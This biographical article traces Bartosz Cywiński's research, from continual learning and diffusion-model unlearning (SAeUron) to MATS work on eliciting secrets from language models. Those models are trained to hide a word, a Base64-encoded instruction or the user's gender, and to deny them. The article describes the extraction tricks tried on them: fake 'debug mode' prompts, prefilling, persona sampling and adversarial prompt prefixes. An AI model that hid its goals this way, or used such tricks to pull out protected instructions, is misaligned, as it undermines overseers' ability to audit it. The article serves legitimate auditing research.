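# The research career of Bartosz Cywiński

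## Studies and first research in Warsaw, 2019 to 2024

Bartosz Cywiński is a machine learning researcher and doctoral student at the Warsaw University of Technology. His best-known work is on secret elicitation, the attempt to discover knowledge that a language model has and uses but does not state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a public benchmark for this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Before that, he worked on image generators and on a more basic failing of neural networks, the loss of old skills as they learn new ones.

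Cywiński's CV lists a bachelor's degree (October 2019 to February 2023) and a master's degree (February 2023 to September 2024, summa cum laude) in computer science, both from the university's Faculty of Electronics and Information Technology. Both theses dealt with continual learning, the training of one model on a sequence of tasks without access to all the earlier data. The bachelor's thesis adapted an existing method to generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. The master's thesis, *Continual learning with diffusion models*, dealt with a newer type of image generator.

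Both theses did well in national contests. The Polish Information Processing Society (PTI) gave the bachelor's thesis an honourable mention in October 2023, out of 106 entries from 21 universities. Cywiński is the only winner listed in PTI's *Najlepsi z najlepszych* (2024) who entered alone. The master's thesis took third prize in December 2024 in a separate contest, which also drew 106 entries, according to PTI's *Metody, modele, algorytmy, sztuczna inteligencja i sieci neuronowe* (2025). While studying, he worked as a machine learning engineer, first at Asseco Business Solutions (March 2022 to March 2023), on recognising products on shop shelves, and then at AI Clearing (November 2023 to May 2024), on tracking the construction of solar farms.

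Cywiński was a research intern in the computer vision group at IDEAS NCBR from April to September 2023, but did not do a doctorate there. IDEAS NCBR was a publicly funded AI research centre that Poland's National Centre for Research and Development set up in 2021. TVP World's *Poland to form new AI institute after outcry over research center management* describes mass resignations there after the centre's founding head, Piotr Sankowski, lost his post in June 2024. In response, the government created the IDEAS Research Institute through a regulation dated 25 February 2025, Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie Rady Ministrów w sprawie utworzenia Instytutu Badawczego IDEAS* (2025). Polish Radio's *Poland launches new research institute to advance AI* (2025) names Sankowski as its head. The institute shares a name and a founder with the old centre but is legally a new organisation. *Censored LLMs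 as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, a March 2026 paper by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, lists both the institute and the university as Cywiński's affiliations.

Two senior researchers, Kamil Deja and Tomasz Trzciński, shaped Cywiński's work in these years. Deja, an assistant professor in the university's Computer Vision Lab, supervised his master's thesis. Warsaw University of Technology's page *dr Kamil Deja* lists generative models and continual learning among Deja's interests. Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) lists him as leader of a project on updating diffusion models with new data and making them unlearn false outputs. Deja finished his doctorate in 2023 under Trzciński, the full professor who leads the lab. Warsaw University of Technology's page *Tomasz Trzciński* lists a grant titled "Deep generative view on continual learning", which ran from 2021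 to 2024, almost exactly the period of Cywiński's work on the subject. Sektor 3.0's page *prof. dr hab. inż. Tomasz Trzciński* lists him as director of research and development at the new IDEAS institute.

### Forgetting and replay

In *GUIDE*, Cywiński, Deja and colleagues (2024) ran a two-task test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier had to learn five of the classes, then the other five without access to the first photographs. When they simply continued training on the new classes, accuracy on the first five fell by 92.69 percentage points, leaving at most about 7%. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training on the second task changes the weights that the first task depends on, while no term in the training objective penalises the drop in accuracy.

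An obvious remedy is to store some old photographs and mix them with the new ones. That works fairly well, but the store takes up memory and keeps growing, and privacy rules may forbid it (medical images would be a natural case). Generative replay avoids the store. A second network, the generator, learns to produce pictures like the old ones, and the classifier trains on these stand-ins together with the new data. For task $i$ the classifier $f$ minimises

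$$\mathcal{L}_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}\sum_{j}\ell\big(f(\hat{x}_k^j),y_k^j\big)+\sum_{j}\ell\big(f(x_i^j),y_i^j\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification error (cross-entropy), $y$ is the correct label, each $\hat{x}_k^j$ is a generated picture from an earlier task $k$, and each $x_i^j$ is a real picture from the current one.

But the generator is also a neural network, and it forgets too. Researchers usually train it on its own earlier output along with the new data, so after several tasks it is learning from copies of copies. One of Cywiński's first two papers is about how to update the generator, and the other is about which pictures to have it generate.

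### Updating the generator in two steps

*Adapt & Align* (Deja, Cywiński and colleagues, 2023) took a method that Deja and others had published in 2022 for variational autoencoders (VAEs) and extended it to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. The space of all such lists is called the latent space. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into pictures while a second network scores how real they look.

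When a new task arrives, the method first trains a local model on the new data alone. It then aligns the local model's latent space with a global one shared by all tasks. A small network, the translator, takes a point in the local space and the task number and maps them to a point in the global space, which a global decoder turns into a picture. At first only the translator learns while the decoder stays frozen, which fits the new data into the global space without disturbing what is already there. The two then train together on the new data and on replayed pictures generated by frozen earlier copies of both. The local model can then be discarded, so memory use does not grow with the number of tasks.

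The GAN version needs a slightly different second stage, because a GAN has no encoder to turn a real picture into an input for the generator. This stage pairs random inputs with the pictures the local generator makes from them, and trains the global generator to reproduce those pictures.

For VAEs, the method also uses "controlled forgetting", which lets the model forget old examples that similar new data can replace. If a real picture from the new task is close enough to a replayed one in the common space (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 by default), the method trains on the real picture instead.

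A toy experiment illustrates the purpose of the alignment. The first task contained handwritten ones, the second zeros, and the third twos and more ones. With ordinary replay, the zeros did not separate cleanly from the ones, and the earlier encodings became deformed. With alignment, the zeros occupied a separate region, and the ones from the third task were encoded near those from the first.

Deja and colleagues measured quality mostly by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. On handwritten digits spread unevenly over ten tasks, ordinary generative replay scored 254. Splitting the training into two steps, the simplest idea in the paper, produced most of the gain, lowering the score to 64. Adding controlled forgetting, the translator and a binary part of the latent space lowered it to 41, a convolutional network lowered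 it to 30, and the GAN version reached 20.

The results on harder pictures are more mixed than one would expect from the averages. CelebA is a set of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with the classes here spread almost evenly over ten tasks. The VAE version scored 89 on it, nearly matching the 88 of a VAE with access to all the data at once, but both scores are poor. The GAN version produced much better pictures, scoring 37, but a GAN with all the data reached 19, so continual training still made the results considerably worse. On simulated detector readings from the ALICE experiment at CERN, measured with a different distance (again, lower is better), the GAN version scored 10.3, worse than the basic VAE version at 6.6 and two rival methods at 7.7 and 7.8.

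The paper also reports a proof of concept that used the common latent space for classification. With CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 37.0% for the best competing method. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, split into twenty tasks, accuracy was 16.6%, only 2.5 percentage points higher than that of an older method that doesn't use replay.

Cywiński was the second of four authors. He probably contributed the extension to GANs, since its code is in his repository and the title of his bachelor's thesis describes the same work. The paper was published in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2025, according to dblp's bibliography page for Kamil Deja.

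### Choosing what to replay

GUIDE, which appeared in March 2024 with Cywiński as first author, is about which pictures to replay rather than how to update the generator. People who store real examples choose carefully which ones to keep, but generative replay had mostly sampled its pictures at random. A random picture of a goldfish tends to show a typical goldfish, which the classifier would have recognised anyway. Earlier research had found that a classifier most often forgets examples near its decision boundary, where it scores two classes about equally, so Cywiński and colleagues set out to generate such examples.

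Their generator was a diffusion model. To train one, researchers add random noise to pictures in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise in a picture $x_t$ at step $t$. Generation runs the process backwards, from pure noise to a picture, removing some of the predicted noise each time. At any step one can also jump ahead and estimate the finished picture:

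$$\hat{z}_0(x_t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}},$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ expresses how much of the original signal remains. This matters for GUIDE because its classifier has only ever trained on clean pictures and would make little of a noisy one.

Say the current task is to learn snowmobiles, and the classifier needs a reminder of fish. The diffusion model from the previous task receives the label "fish", $y_{\text{old}}$. At each step the classifier $f$ judges the estimated finished picture, and GUIDE picks the new class $y_{\text{new}}$ to which it currently gives the highest score. The predicted noise then becomes

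$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t,t,y_{\text{old}})=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y_{\text{old}})+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(\hat{z}_0(x_t)),\,y_{\text{new}}\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\ell$ points towards changes that would make the picture look less like the new class. Adding it to the predicted noise makes the next step remove those changes, so the picture moves towards the new class, with a strength set by $s$. The result is a fish on a snowy background rather than a snowmobile, because this diffusion model has never seen a snowmobile. The fish is still correctly labelled, but it is harder for this particular classifier to recognise. GUIDE makes such pictures throughout training, so they keep targeting the classifier's weak spots as these change.

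Cywiński and his co-authors checked that the pictures lie near the boundary by nudging each one slightly toward a new class and counting how often the classifier's prediction changed. It changed for 72.66% of GUIDE's pictures and 55.13% of random ones.

For the main comparison they divided CIFAR-10 into two or five tasks, CIFAR-100 into five or ten, and ImageNet-100, which has larger pictures, into five. The baselines included replay with VAEs and GANs, two methods that replay internal features instead of whole pictures, and DDGR, an earlier method that uses a diffusion model. For the most informative of these methods, the table gives the average accuracy over all tasks after the last one, in per cent. "Real old data" is a classifier that keeps every earlier picture, which they treat as a rough upper limit.

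| Method | CIFAR-10, 2 tasks | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 47.22 | 18.95 | 16.92 | 9.12 | 13.49 |
| GFR (feature replay) | 64.13 | 26.70 | 34.80 | 21.90 | 32.95 |
| DDGR | 80.03 | 43.69 | 28.11 | 15.99 | 25.59 |
| Random diffusion replay | 77.43 | 59.00 | 28.25 | 15.90 | 23.92 |
| GUIDE | 81.29 | 64.47 | 41.66 | 26.13 | 39.07 |
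| Real old data | 85.63 | 86.41 | 73.07 | 64.15 | 50.59 |

The fairest comparison is with random diffusion replay, since only the choice of pictures differs. GUIDE scores higher in every column, by about 4 points in the easiest and 15 on ImageNet-100. The direction of the steering also matters. Cywiński and his co-authors tried three other ways of using a classifier's gradient, such as steering towards more typical examples of the old classes, and the best of these reached 31.35% on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks.

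GUIDE forgets less but learns the newest task slightly worse, and raising $s$ strengthens both effects until the generated images themselves break down. GFR, which replays features, forgot less than GUIDE on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, but mainly because it hardly updates its feature extractor after the first task, which leaves it worse overall. With ten tasks, GUIDE recovers only about 10 of the 48 points that separate random replay from real data. Cywiński and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the diffusion model, which itself forgets from task to task and gradually loses variety that better selection cannot restore.

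Later work has focused on that weakness. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that plain replay can degrade a diffusion model as its denoising drifts, and counters this partly with distillation, in which the updated model learns to match its predecessor's noise predictions. In *Joint Diffusion Models in Continual Learning*, Skierś and Deja (2025) merged the classifier and the diffusion model into one network and outperformed earlier generative replay. The technique is still in use, for example in *DR.WILSS* (Marx, 2026), which applies it to segmentation, where a model marks which parts of a picture show which object.

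After a summer internship at the CISPA research centre in 2024, Cywiński began a doctorate that October on the mechanistic interpretability of vision models, with Trzciński as his adviser. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Zars (2026), in *Analysing the decision making of machine learning models*, contrasts it with older explanation methods, which trace an output to the inputs that influenced it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for meaningful features in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and then alter them to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. GUIDE had steered a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient, which did not require understanding the model's internal computations.

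## Looking inside image generators, 2024 to 2025

Cywiński turned from training image generators to studying their internals during his 2024 internship at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. According to his CV, he worked on the interpretability of diffusion models in its SprintML Lab from July to September. His doctorate, planned to last until 2028, is in the same area. On his website in mid-2025, he described himself as "mostly excited about using interpretability to understand and fix weird model behaviors".

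### The layers that decide what a sign says

Many diffusion models can draw legible words, for instance on a street sign. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025), Łukasz Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, including Deja, looked for the parts of the model that determine those words. Staniszewski and Cywiński were joint first authors and did the work at CISPA.

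A diffusion model takes in its prompt through attention layers. Each layer turns the prompt's numerical representation $e$ into keys, $K=eW^K$, and values, $V=eW^V$, where $W^K$ and $W^V$ are learned matrices. The keys determine how much each patch of the image draws on each part of the prompt, and the values are the information the patch receives.

Staniszewski and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Suppose the researchers save the keys and values that came from the prompt when the model draws a sign saying "Love". They then have it draw a sign saying "STOP", but overwrite the keys and values in one layer with the saved ones. If the sign reads "Love", that layer determines the wording. They tested every such layer in three models and scored the pictures with text-recognition software. For the two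 older models, they could simply feed the other prompt into the layer instead. That doesn't work in Stable Diffusion 3, where each layer passes on a modified version of the prompt.

Only 3 of 70 layers in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), 1 of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and 1 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3 had much effect. These layers hold 0.61%, 0.21% and 0.23% of the models' parameters, respectively. When the substituted prompt also described a different scene, the words in the image changed but the scene stayed the same.

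The researchers then fine-tuned only the three SDXL layers, which steadily improved the model's spelling. Fine-tuning all the layers of this type improved spelling faster at first, but after about 20 passes through the data the pictures lost much of their variety. The researchers also used patching to edit the words in generated pictures. On SDXL, patching was three times as fast as prompt-to-prompt, an established editing method, and slightly better at getting the new words right. On Stable Diffusion 3, an adapted version of prompt-to-prompt wrote the new words far more accurately than patching (0.90 against 0.68 on a character-matching score) but altered more of the picture.

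They also used patching to replace offensive words that a user asks for, once a language model has spotted them. On Stable Diffusion 3, the average toxicity score over 400 prompts was 0.571 with an existing safety method, 0.018 with patching, and 0.015 with a cleaned-up prompt for the whole model. Patching is therefore preferable only if one wants the rest of the picture to stay as it would have been. Staniszewski and colleagues think preserving the rest is worthwhile even if the user never sees the original, because it keeps the emotions expressed in the prompt.

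### How SAeUron removes a concept

Patching had located the layers that mattered for text but had not shown what their activations represent. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) turned to individual features and used them for concept unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. The concept might be nudity, or the style of an artist who never consented to being copied. Retraining on cleaned data is expensive, so most methods fine-tune the weights to suppress the unwanted concept, which makes it hard to tell what has changed inside the model.

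Reading a network neuron by neuron doesn't get far, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned set:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a strength. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero, which is what makes the code sparse. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the few active directions plus a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. In SAeUron there are 20,480 features, 16 times the length of $x$, and $k$ is 32. Training minimises

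$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the second term brings back features that have stopped activating. During training, the limit of 32 is an average over a batch, so a detailed patch of a picture can use more features than a plain background. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for.

Cywiński and Deja trained their autoencoders on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapted to UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. They disabled the model's attention blocks one at a time, found that disabling one block degraded objects most and disabling another degraded styles most, and trained an autoencoder on each of the two. Each autoencoder learned from all 50 denoising steps, whereas some earlier researchers had trained a separate one for each step. Each position in the model's 16-by-16 feature map served as one training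 example.

To find the features for a concept $c$, they compared activations from prompts that contain it, $D_c$, with activations from prompts that don't, $D_{\neg c}$. If $\mu(i,t,D)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ at denoising step $t$, its share of all feature activity is

$$p_i(t,D)=\frac{\mu(i,t,D)}{\delta+\sum_j\mu(j,t,D)},$$

with a tiny $\delta$ to avoid division by zero. The feature's score for $c$ is the difference between its shares in the two sets, $p_i(t,D_c)-p_i(t,D_{\neg c})$. A feature that supplies 5% of all feature activity in cat pictures and 1% elsewhere would score 0.04. Most features score close to zero. The method takes the top few, $F_c$, and changes them while the model is generating:

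$$z_i\leftarrow\gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,z_i\quad\text{if } i\in F_c\ \text{and}\ z_i>\mu(i,t,D).$$

The multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative, so the decoder subtracts the feature's direction instead of adding it. The second condition exempts any patch where the feature is no stronger than its average over the whole validation set $D$.

For cats, Cywiński and Deja used 80 prompts, kept only the highest-scoring feature at each step and set the multiplier to −15. When the model draws a cat in the style of Van Gogh, the autoencoder encodes each patch, and the method reverses the cat feature where it is strong and leaves the other features unchanged. It also adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The result passes to the next block, and the process repeats at every step.

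This worked on cats. The benchmark's classifier then recognised them in only 0.6% of the pictures that should have shown them. But it also recognised dogs in only 0.0% and rabbits in 3.0% of theirs, while the other 17 classes stayed at 84.8% or more. Cywiński and Deja traced the damage to dogs to a feature for animal heads, which their score selects for both cats and dogs during the first ten of 100 denoising steps. An advantage of the method is that they could find this cause. Similarity between classes doesn't obviously explain everything, though, because removing fish cut the recognition of rabbits to 4.6%.

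### Benchmark results, attacks and limits

UnlearnCanvas measures how often the classifier fails to recognise the removed concept, how often it still recognises other concepts of the same kind, and how often it still recognises concepts of the other kind (objects when a style is removed, or styles when an object is removed). In an early version of the paper, SAeUron scored 96.8%, 98.7% and 98.1% on these measures when removing styles. Its average was 97.9%, compared with 91.2% for the best earlier method.

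Objects were harder. The same version gives 84.2%, 90.1% and 76.8%, an average of 83.7%, second to SalUn, a method that fine-tunes selected weights, at 94.3%. In the final version, the class-by-class results average 78.8% for removal and 95.5% for keeping other objects, a shift towards retention. Some objects mostly remained after attempted removal, with the classifier still recognising humans in 91.4% of pictures and statues in 73.0%.

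Most other methods train a new model for each concept, but one sparse autoencoder can handle many. Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another and found that SAeUron preserved far more of the model's other abilities than competing methods did.

They also tested it with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for a five-token prefix to the prompt that brings the removed concept back. The attack barely affected the removal of styles. With 143 prompts that make the unmodified model produce nudity, it succeeded in 1.4% of cases, compared with 2.1% for the next best method and over 70% for several others. Removal of objects, however, became much less successful under attack. Cywiński and Deja argue that most of the attack's successes against object removal are spurious, because the classifier has to choose a label even when the object is missing, and the attack counts as successful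 if that label happens to be right. The measured similarity between the pictures and the object's name rose only slightly, from 0.233 to 0.240. Their explanation is plausible, since 40 independent random guesses among 20 classes would hit the right one at least once about 87% of the time. But the same reasoning weakens the removal scores, because a spoiled picture with nothing recognisable in it also counts as a successful removal.

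The method slows generation by about 10%, and its success depends on the autoencoder's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the styles, removal succeeded 99.8% of the time for those styles and 51.0% for the rest. The method had almost no effect on broad categories such as hate, harassment and violence, where 44.6% of pictures were still inappropriate, compared with 46.9% for the unmodified model. They attribute this to the autoencoder's features, which correspond to visible parts such as ears and whiskers.

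### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

While Cywiński and Deja were applying SAEs to images, several groups working on language models were losing confidence in them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, but the SAEs did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. (Arthur Conmy, a member of the team, began mentoring Cywiński in June 2025.) *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the same conference as SAeUron, reported that simple baselines could match SAEs on several detection tasks, though it did not rule out other uses.

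Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned whether the learned features mean much. They fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values, and the resulting SAEs still scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour. Cywiński and Deja had seen something somewhat similar: even randomly chosen features of their trained autoencoder identified the object in a picture much better than guessing. The features picked by their score did better still, with about two per object. They also boosted the features for a style while the model drew from an empty prompt, and the style appeared, which is direct evidence that those features affect the output.

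*D-Scope* (2026), however, uses SAEs to steer a newer type of diffusion model. It cites a 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which argues that SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features, and SAeUron's score is meant to select such features.

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest equivalent of a linear probe for image generators. It averages a model's activations over pictures with and without a concept, takes the difference as the concept's direction, and subtracts that direction wherever it appears. Gaintseva and colleagues object that SAEs are unstable, need a lot of compute to train, and give no control over which concepts can be erased. Training does take compute, but a modest amount, since SAeUron's two autoencoders took about 28 and 59 hours on one graphics card. The lack of control seems the more serious objection, given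 the results on unseen styles.

Later researchers tested SAeUron. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, used it to remove dogs in cartoon style, which also spoiled flowers in cartoon style. They blame features shared between concepts, as Cywiński and Deja had for cats and dogs. To keep concepts apart, they train their own autoencoder. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, use labels during training to tie each concept to a single feature. In their test, which removed nine objects in turn, SAeUron's removal accuracy was 64% and SAEmnesia's was 92.4%.

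The most damaging test of SAeUron came from much the same group. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check the pictures for visible faults such as grey blobs. It found them in 57% of pictures after SAeUron had removed an object, and in 2% when nothing had been removed. SAeUron's large negative multipliers push activations well outside the range the diffusion model normally produces. The features still located the objects precisely, so Cassano and colleagues kept them as detectors. Instead of applying the multipliers, they overwrote each detected patch with one from elsewhere in the same feature map. The table gives their results for objects, in per cent, with SalUn's published scores for comparison.

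| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Pictures with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | not given |
| SAeUron | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron with patch replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia with patch replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 15.5 |

So for objects, the problem lies more in how SAeUron uses its features than in the features themselves. Patch replacement isn't a complete fix, since it left SAeUron somewhat more vulnerable to attack (removal accuracy under attack fell to 28.3%, compared with 34.2% with the multipliers). The criticism may well not apply to styles, because the faults come mainly from large multipliers, and Cywiński and Deja used −1 for all styles, compared with −5 to −30 for objects.

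### Erased or only suppressed

Cywiński and Deja criticise fine-tuning methods for often masking a concept instead of removing it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) supports this criticism with a different kind of test. The original model starts a picture containing the concept, and the model meant to have the concept erased takes over after 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps. Models edited with RECE and STEREO, two methods that had resisted adversarial prompts well, still reproduced the erased concept.

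By that standard, SAeUron also only suppresses concepts. It never changes the diffusion model's weights, so detaching its autoencoder restores the original model exactly, as Cassano and colleagues point out about their own autoencoder. This hardly matters for a company that runs the model on its own servers, and being able to undo the change may even be useful. But SAeUron gives no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without the autoencoder.

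Cywiński and Deja presented SAeUron at the ICML conference on 15 July 2025. By then Cywiński had tried sparse autoencoders on a language model trained to keep a word secret.

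## MATS and the secrets of language models, 2025

That experiment came out of MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. MATS (2025) advertised the summer round as ten weeks of research in Berkeley, California, with housing, a $12,000 stipend and at least an hour a week with a mentor. Some scholars then stay on for another six to twelve months. The summer round was the eighth, and according to MATS's *Summer 2025* it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors.

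The dates suggest that Cywiński changed mentors during the programme, although Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, co-wrote both of his 2025 papers on secrets. Nanda chooses scholars separately and earlier than most mentors. In *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, Nanda (2025) invited applications for the summer by 28 February. Nanda's *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* describes the following round, in which about 32 candidates spend five weeks online, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight continue to the in-person phase. Of those who took part only in the online phase for summer 2025, five found other mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

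Cywiński's first paper on secrets fits this pattern, as it came out on 21 May 2025, almost four weeks before the main programme began. Cywiński and Emil Ryd of Oxford University were joint first authors. In the acknowledgements they describe the paper as MATS work and thank "members of Neel's MATS group". Cywiński gives 16 June as the start of MATS 8.0 and names Arthur Conmy and Anthropic's Sam Marks as mentors. MATS (2025) lists Conmy as the mentor for Cywiński's project that round and Joe Benton as the mentor for a different project by Ryd. So Cywiński probably started in Nanda's online phase and then spent the main programme with Conmy and Marks.

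Conmy and Marks were the main advisers on the second paper, in October, and Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan also advised on it. The paper evaluates interpretability techniques on safety problems and compares them with baselines, which is how MATS's *Arthur Conmy* describes the work of Conmy's scholars.

### The Taboo model

By 2025, Cywiński was mainly interested in methods for explaining odd model behaviour. Such methods are easier to test on a behaviour whose cause is already known, so in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a behaviour in a model. They named the model after Taboo, a board game in which players describe a word without saying it.

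They trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, each with a different common noun as its secret. Another language model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The secret word never appears in the conversations or in the prompts given to the finished model. To give good hints about new aspects of the word, the model therefore has to infer it from the descriptions. It also learns not to confirm the word when a user guesses correctly.

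Each of the 20 versions of the model had a secret word, such as "smile". Black-box methods try to find the word using only the model's inputs and outputs. The simplest method, asking for the word, never worked on any version. Trickier prompts, such as an announcement that debug mode was on, succeeded in 2.4% of attempts. The researchers also tried prefilling, where they wrote the start of the model's reply ("My secret word is") and let the model finish it. This succeeded in 2% of attempts at the start of a conversation but in 57.5% after three rounds of hints. They also showed a hint to a second language model and asked it to guess the word. It was right 54.5% of the time, and for 19 of the 20 words it was right at least once in ten tries.

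White-box methods also use the model's internals. The logit lens reads intermediate activations as if they were the model's final prediction of the next word. A language model keeps a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds something to that vector. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final steps to a vector from an earlier layer:

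$$p_{\ell,t}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell,t})\big),$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling. In the "smile" version, the probability of "smile" peaked at around layers 30 to 37, although the word never appeared in the reply. Such peaks often came at small words like "a" and "the", where the secret word could plausibly come next. To turn this into a guess, the researchers averaged the probability of each candidate word $w$ over all positions $R$ in the reply:

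$$s(w)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}p_{32,t}(w).$$

They left out any word the model had actually written, since that could not be the secret, and took the highest-scoring words that remained.

They also ran the activations from layer 32 through an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and ranked the features by their average strength over the reply. Feature 9936, which corresponds to "smile", was strongly active at several points. To score this method automatically, they had matched each secret word to its feature by hand beforehand. The results therefore measure how often the right feature ranked highly, but not whether someone could recognise what it means.

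The table gives results in per cent over all 20 versions, with ten prompts for each. The figures for the tricky prompts are averages over four sets of ten.

| Method | Right at least once in ten | Most common guess right | Right over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tricky prompts | 17.5 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Prefilling, no earlier conversation | 15.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
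| Prefilling after three hints | 70.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| Second model guesses from hints | 95.0 | 80.0 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, top word | 35.0 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 |

The white-box methods did better than asking the model directly, but worse than a second model that simply read the hints, even when they were allowed five guesses and it was allowed only one. Cywiński and Ryd give little weight to this comparison because they doubt that guessing from the output would work on a model that actively conceals a goal. That is reasonable, but it also means Taboo was a poor test of whether looking inside a model reveals anything that reading its output does not. Cywiński and colleagues presented the work at a workshop on actionable interpretability,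 at the same ICML conference as SAeUron.

### Three families of secrets

The October paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, dealt with this weakness in two ways. Cywiński and colleagues added secrets that are harder to guess from the output, and they measured how much each method helps someone who can already see the output. They trained three families of models:

- **Taboo** returned with the words "gold", "moon" and "cloud". This time the training data included 150 examples of refusing to reveal the word, alongside 300 conversations with hints.
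- **Secret side constraint** models receive an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. They follow the instruction but refuse to reveal it. In one training example, a question about the first smartphones comes with an encoded instruction to answer as a telegram, and the reply is in capitals with "STOP" between the sentences. This family uses the larger Llama 3.3 70B, because the model has to be able to decode Base64.
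- **User gender** models answer as if the user were a woman or, in the other version, a man. Asked how much iron the user needs each day, the female version gives 18 mg and the male version 8 mg. Asked for the user's gender, both decline to say.

Cywiński came up with the ideas for Taboo and the gender models, trained the two new families, and ran the experiments. Rowan Wang and Marks came up with the side constraint.

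Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers checked that the models had learned them. For gender, they used 400 two-choice questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. In all three families, the trained models did about as well as the original models did with the secret written in the prompt.

They then set up an auditing game, in which a smaller language model, the auditor, tries to guess the secret. They chose a smaller model because people may one day have to check AI systems more capable than any available auditor. The auditor sees one prompt and reply, knows what kind of secret to look for, and receives the output of one elicitation method. The baseline auditor sees only the prompt and reply. An auditor gets one guess at a word or gender and five at the side constraint. GPT-4 scores each of the five for similarity to the real instruction, and the best score counts.

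There were two sets of prompts. Standard prompts are everyday requests, such as asking for a hint or advice on posture. Direct prompts are attempts to get the model to reveal its secret, such as claiming that the game is over and someone needs the word for their notes.

### Which methods worked

The black-box methods included prefilling and a variation called user persona sampling. In user persona sampling, the assistant has refused to reveal the secret but suggested that the user can guess it, and the model completes the user's reply, which begins "Yes, it's". The method uses an idea from earlier work by Marks and others that training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as the assistant and may not carry over when it writes as the user.

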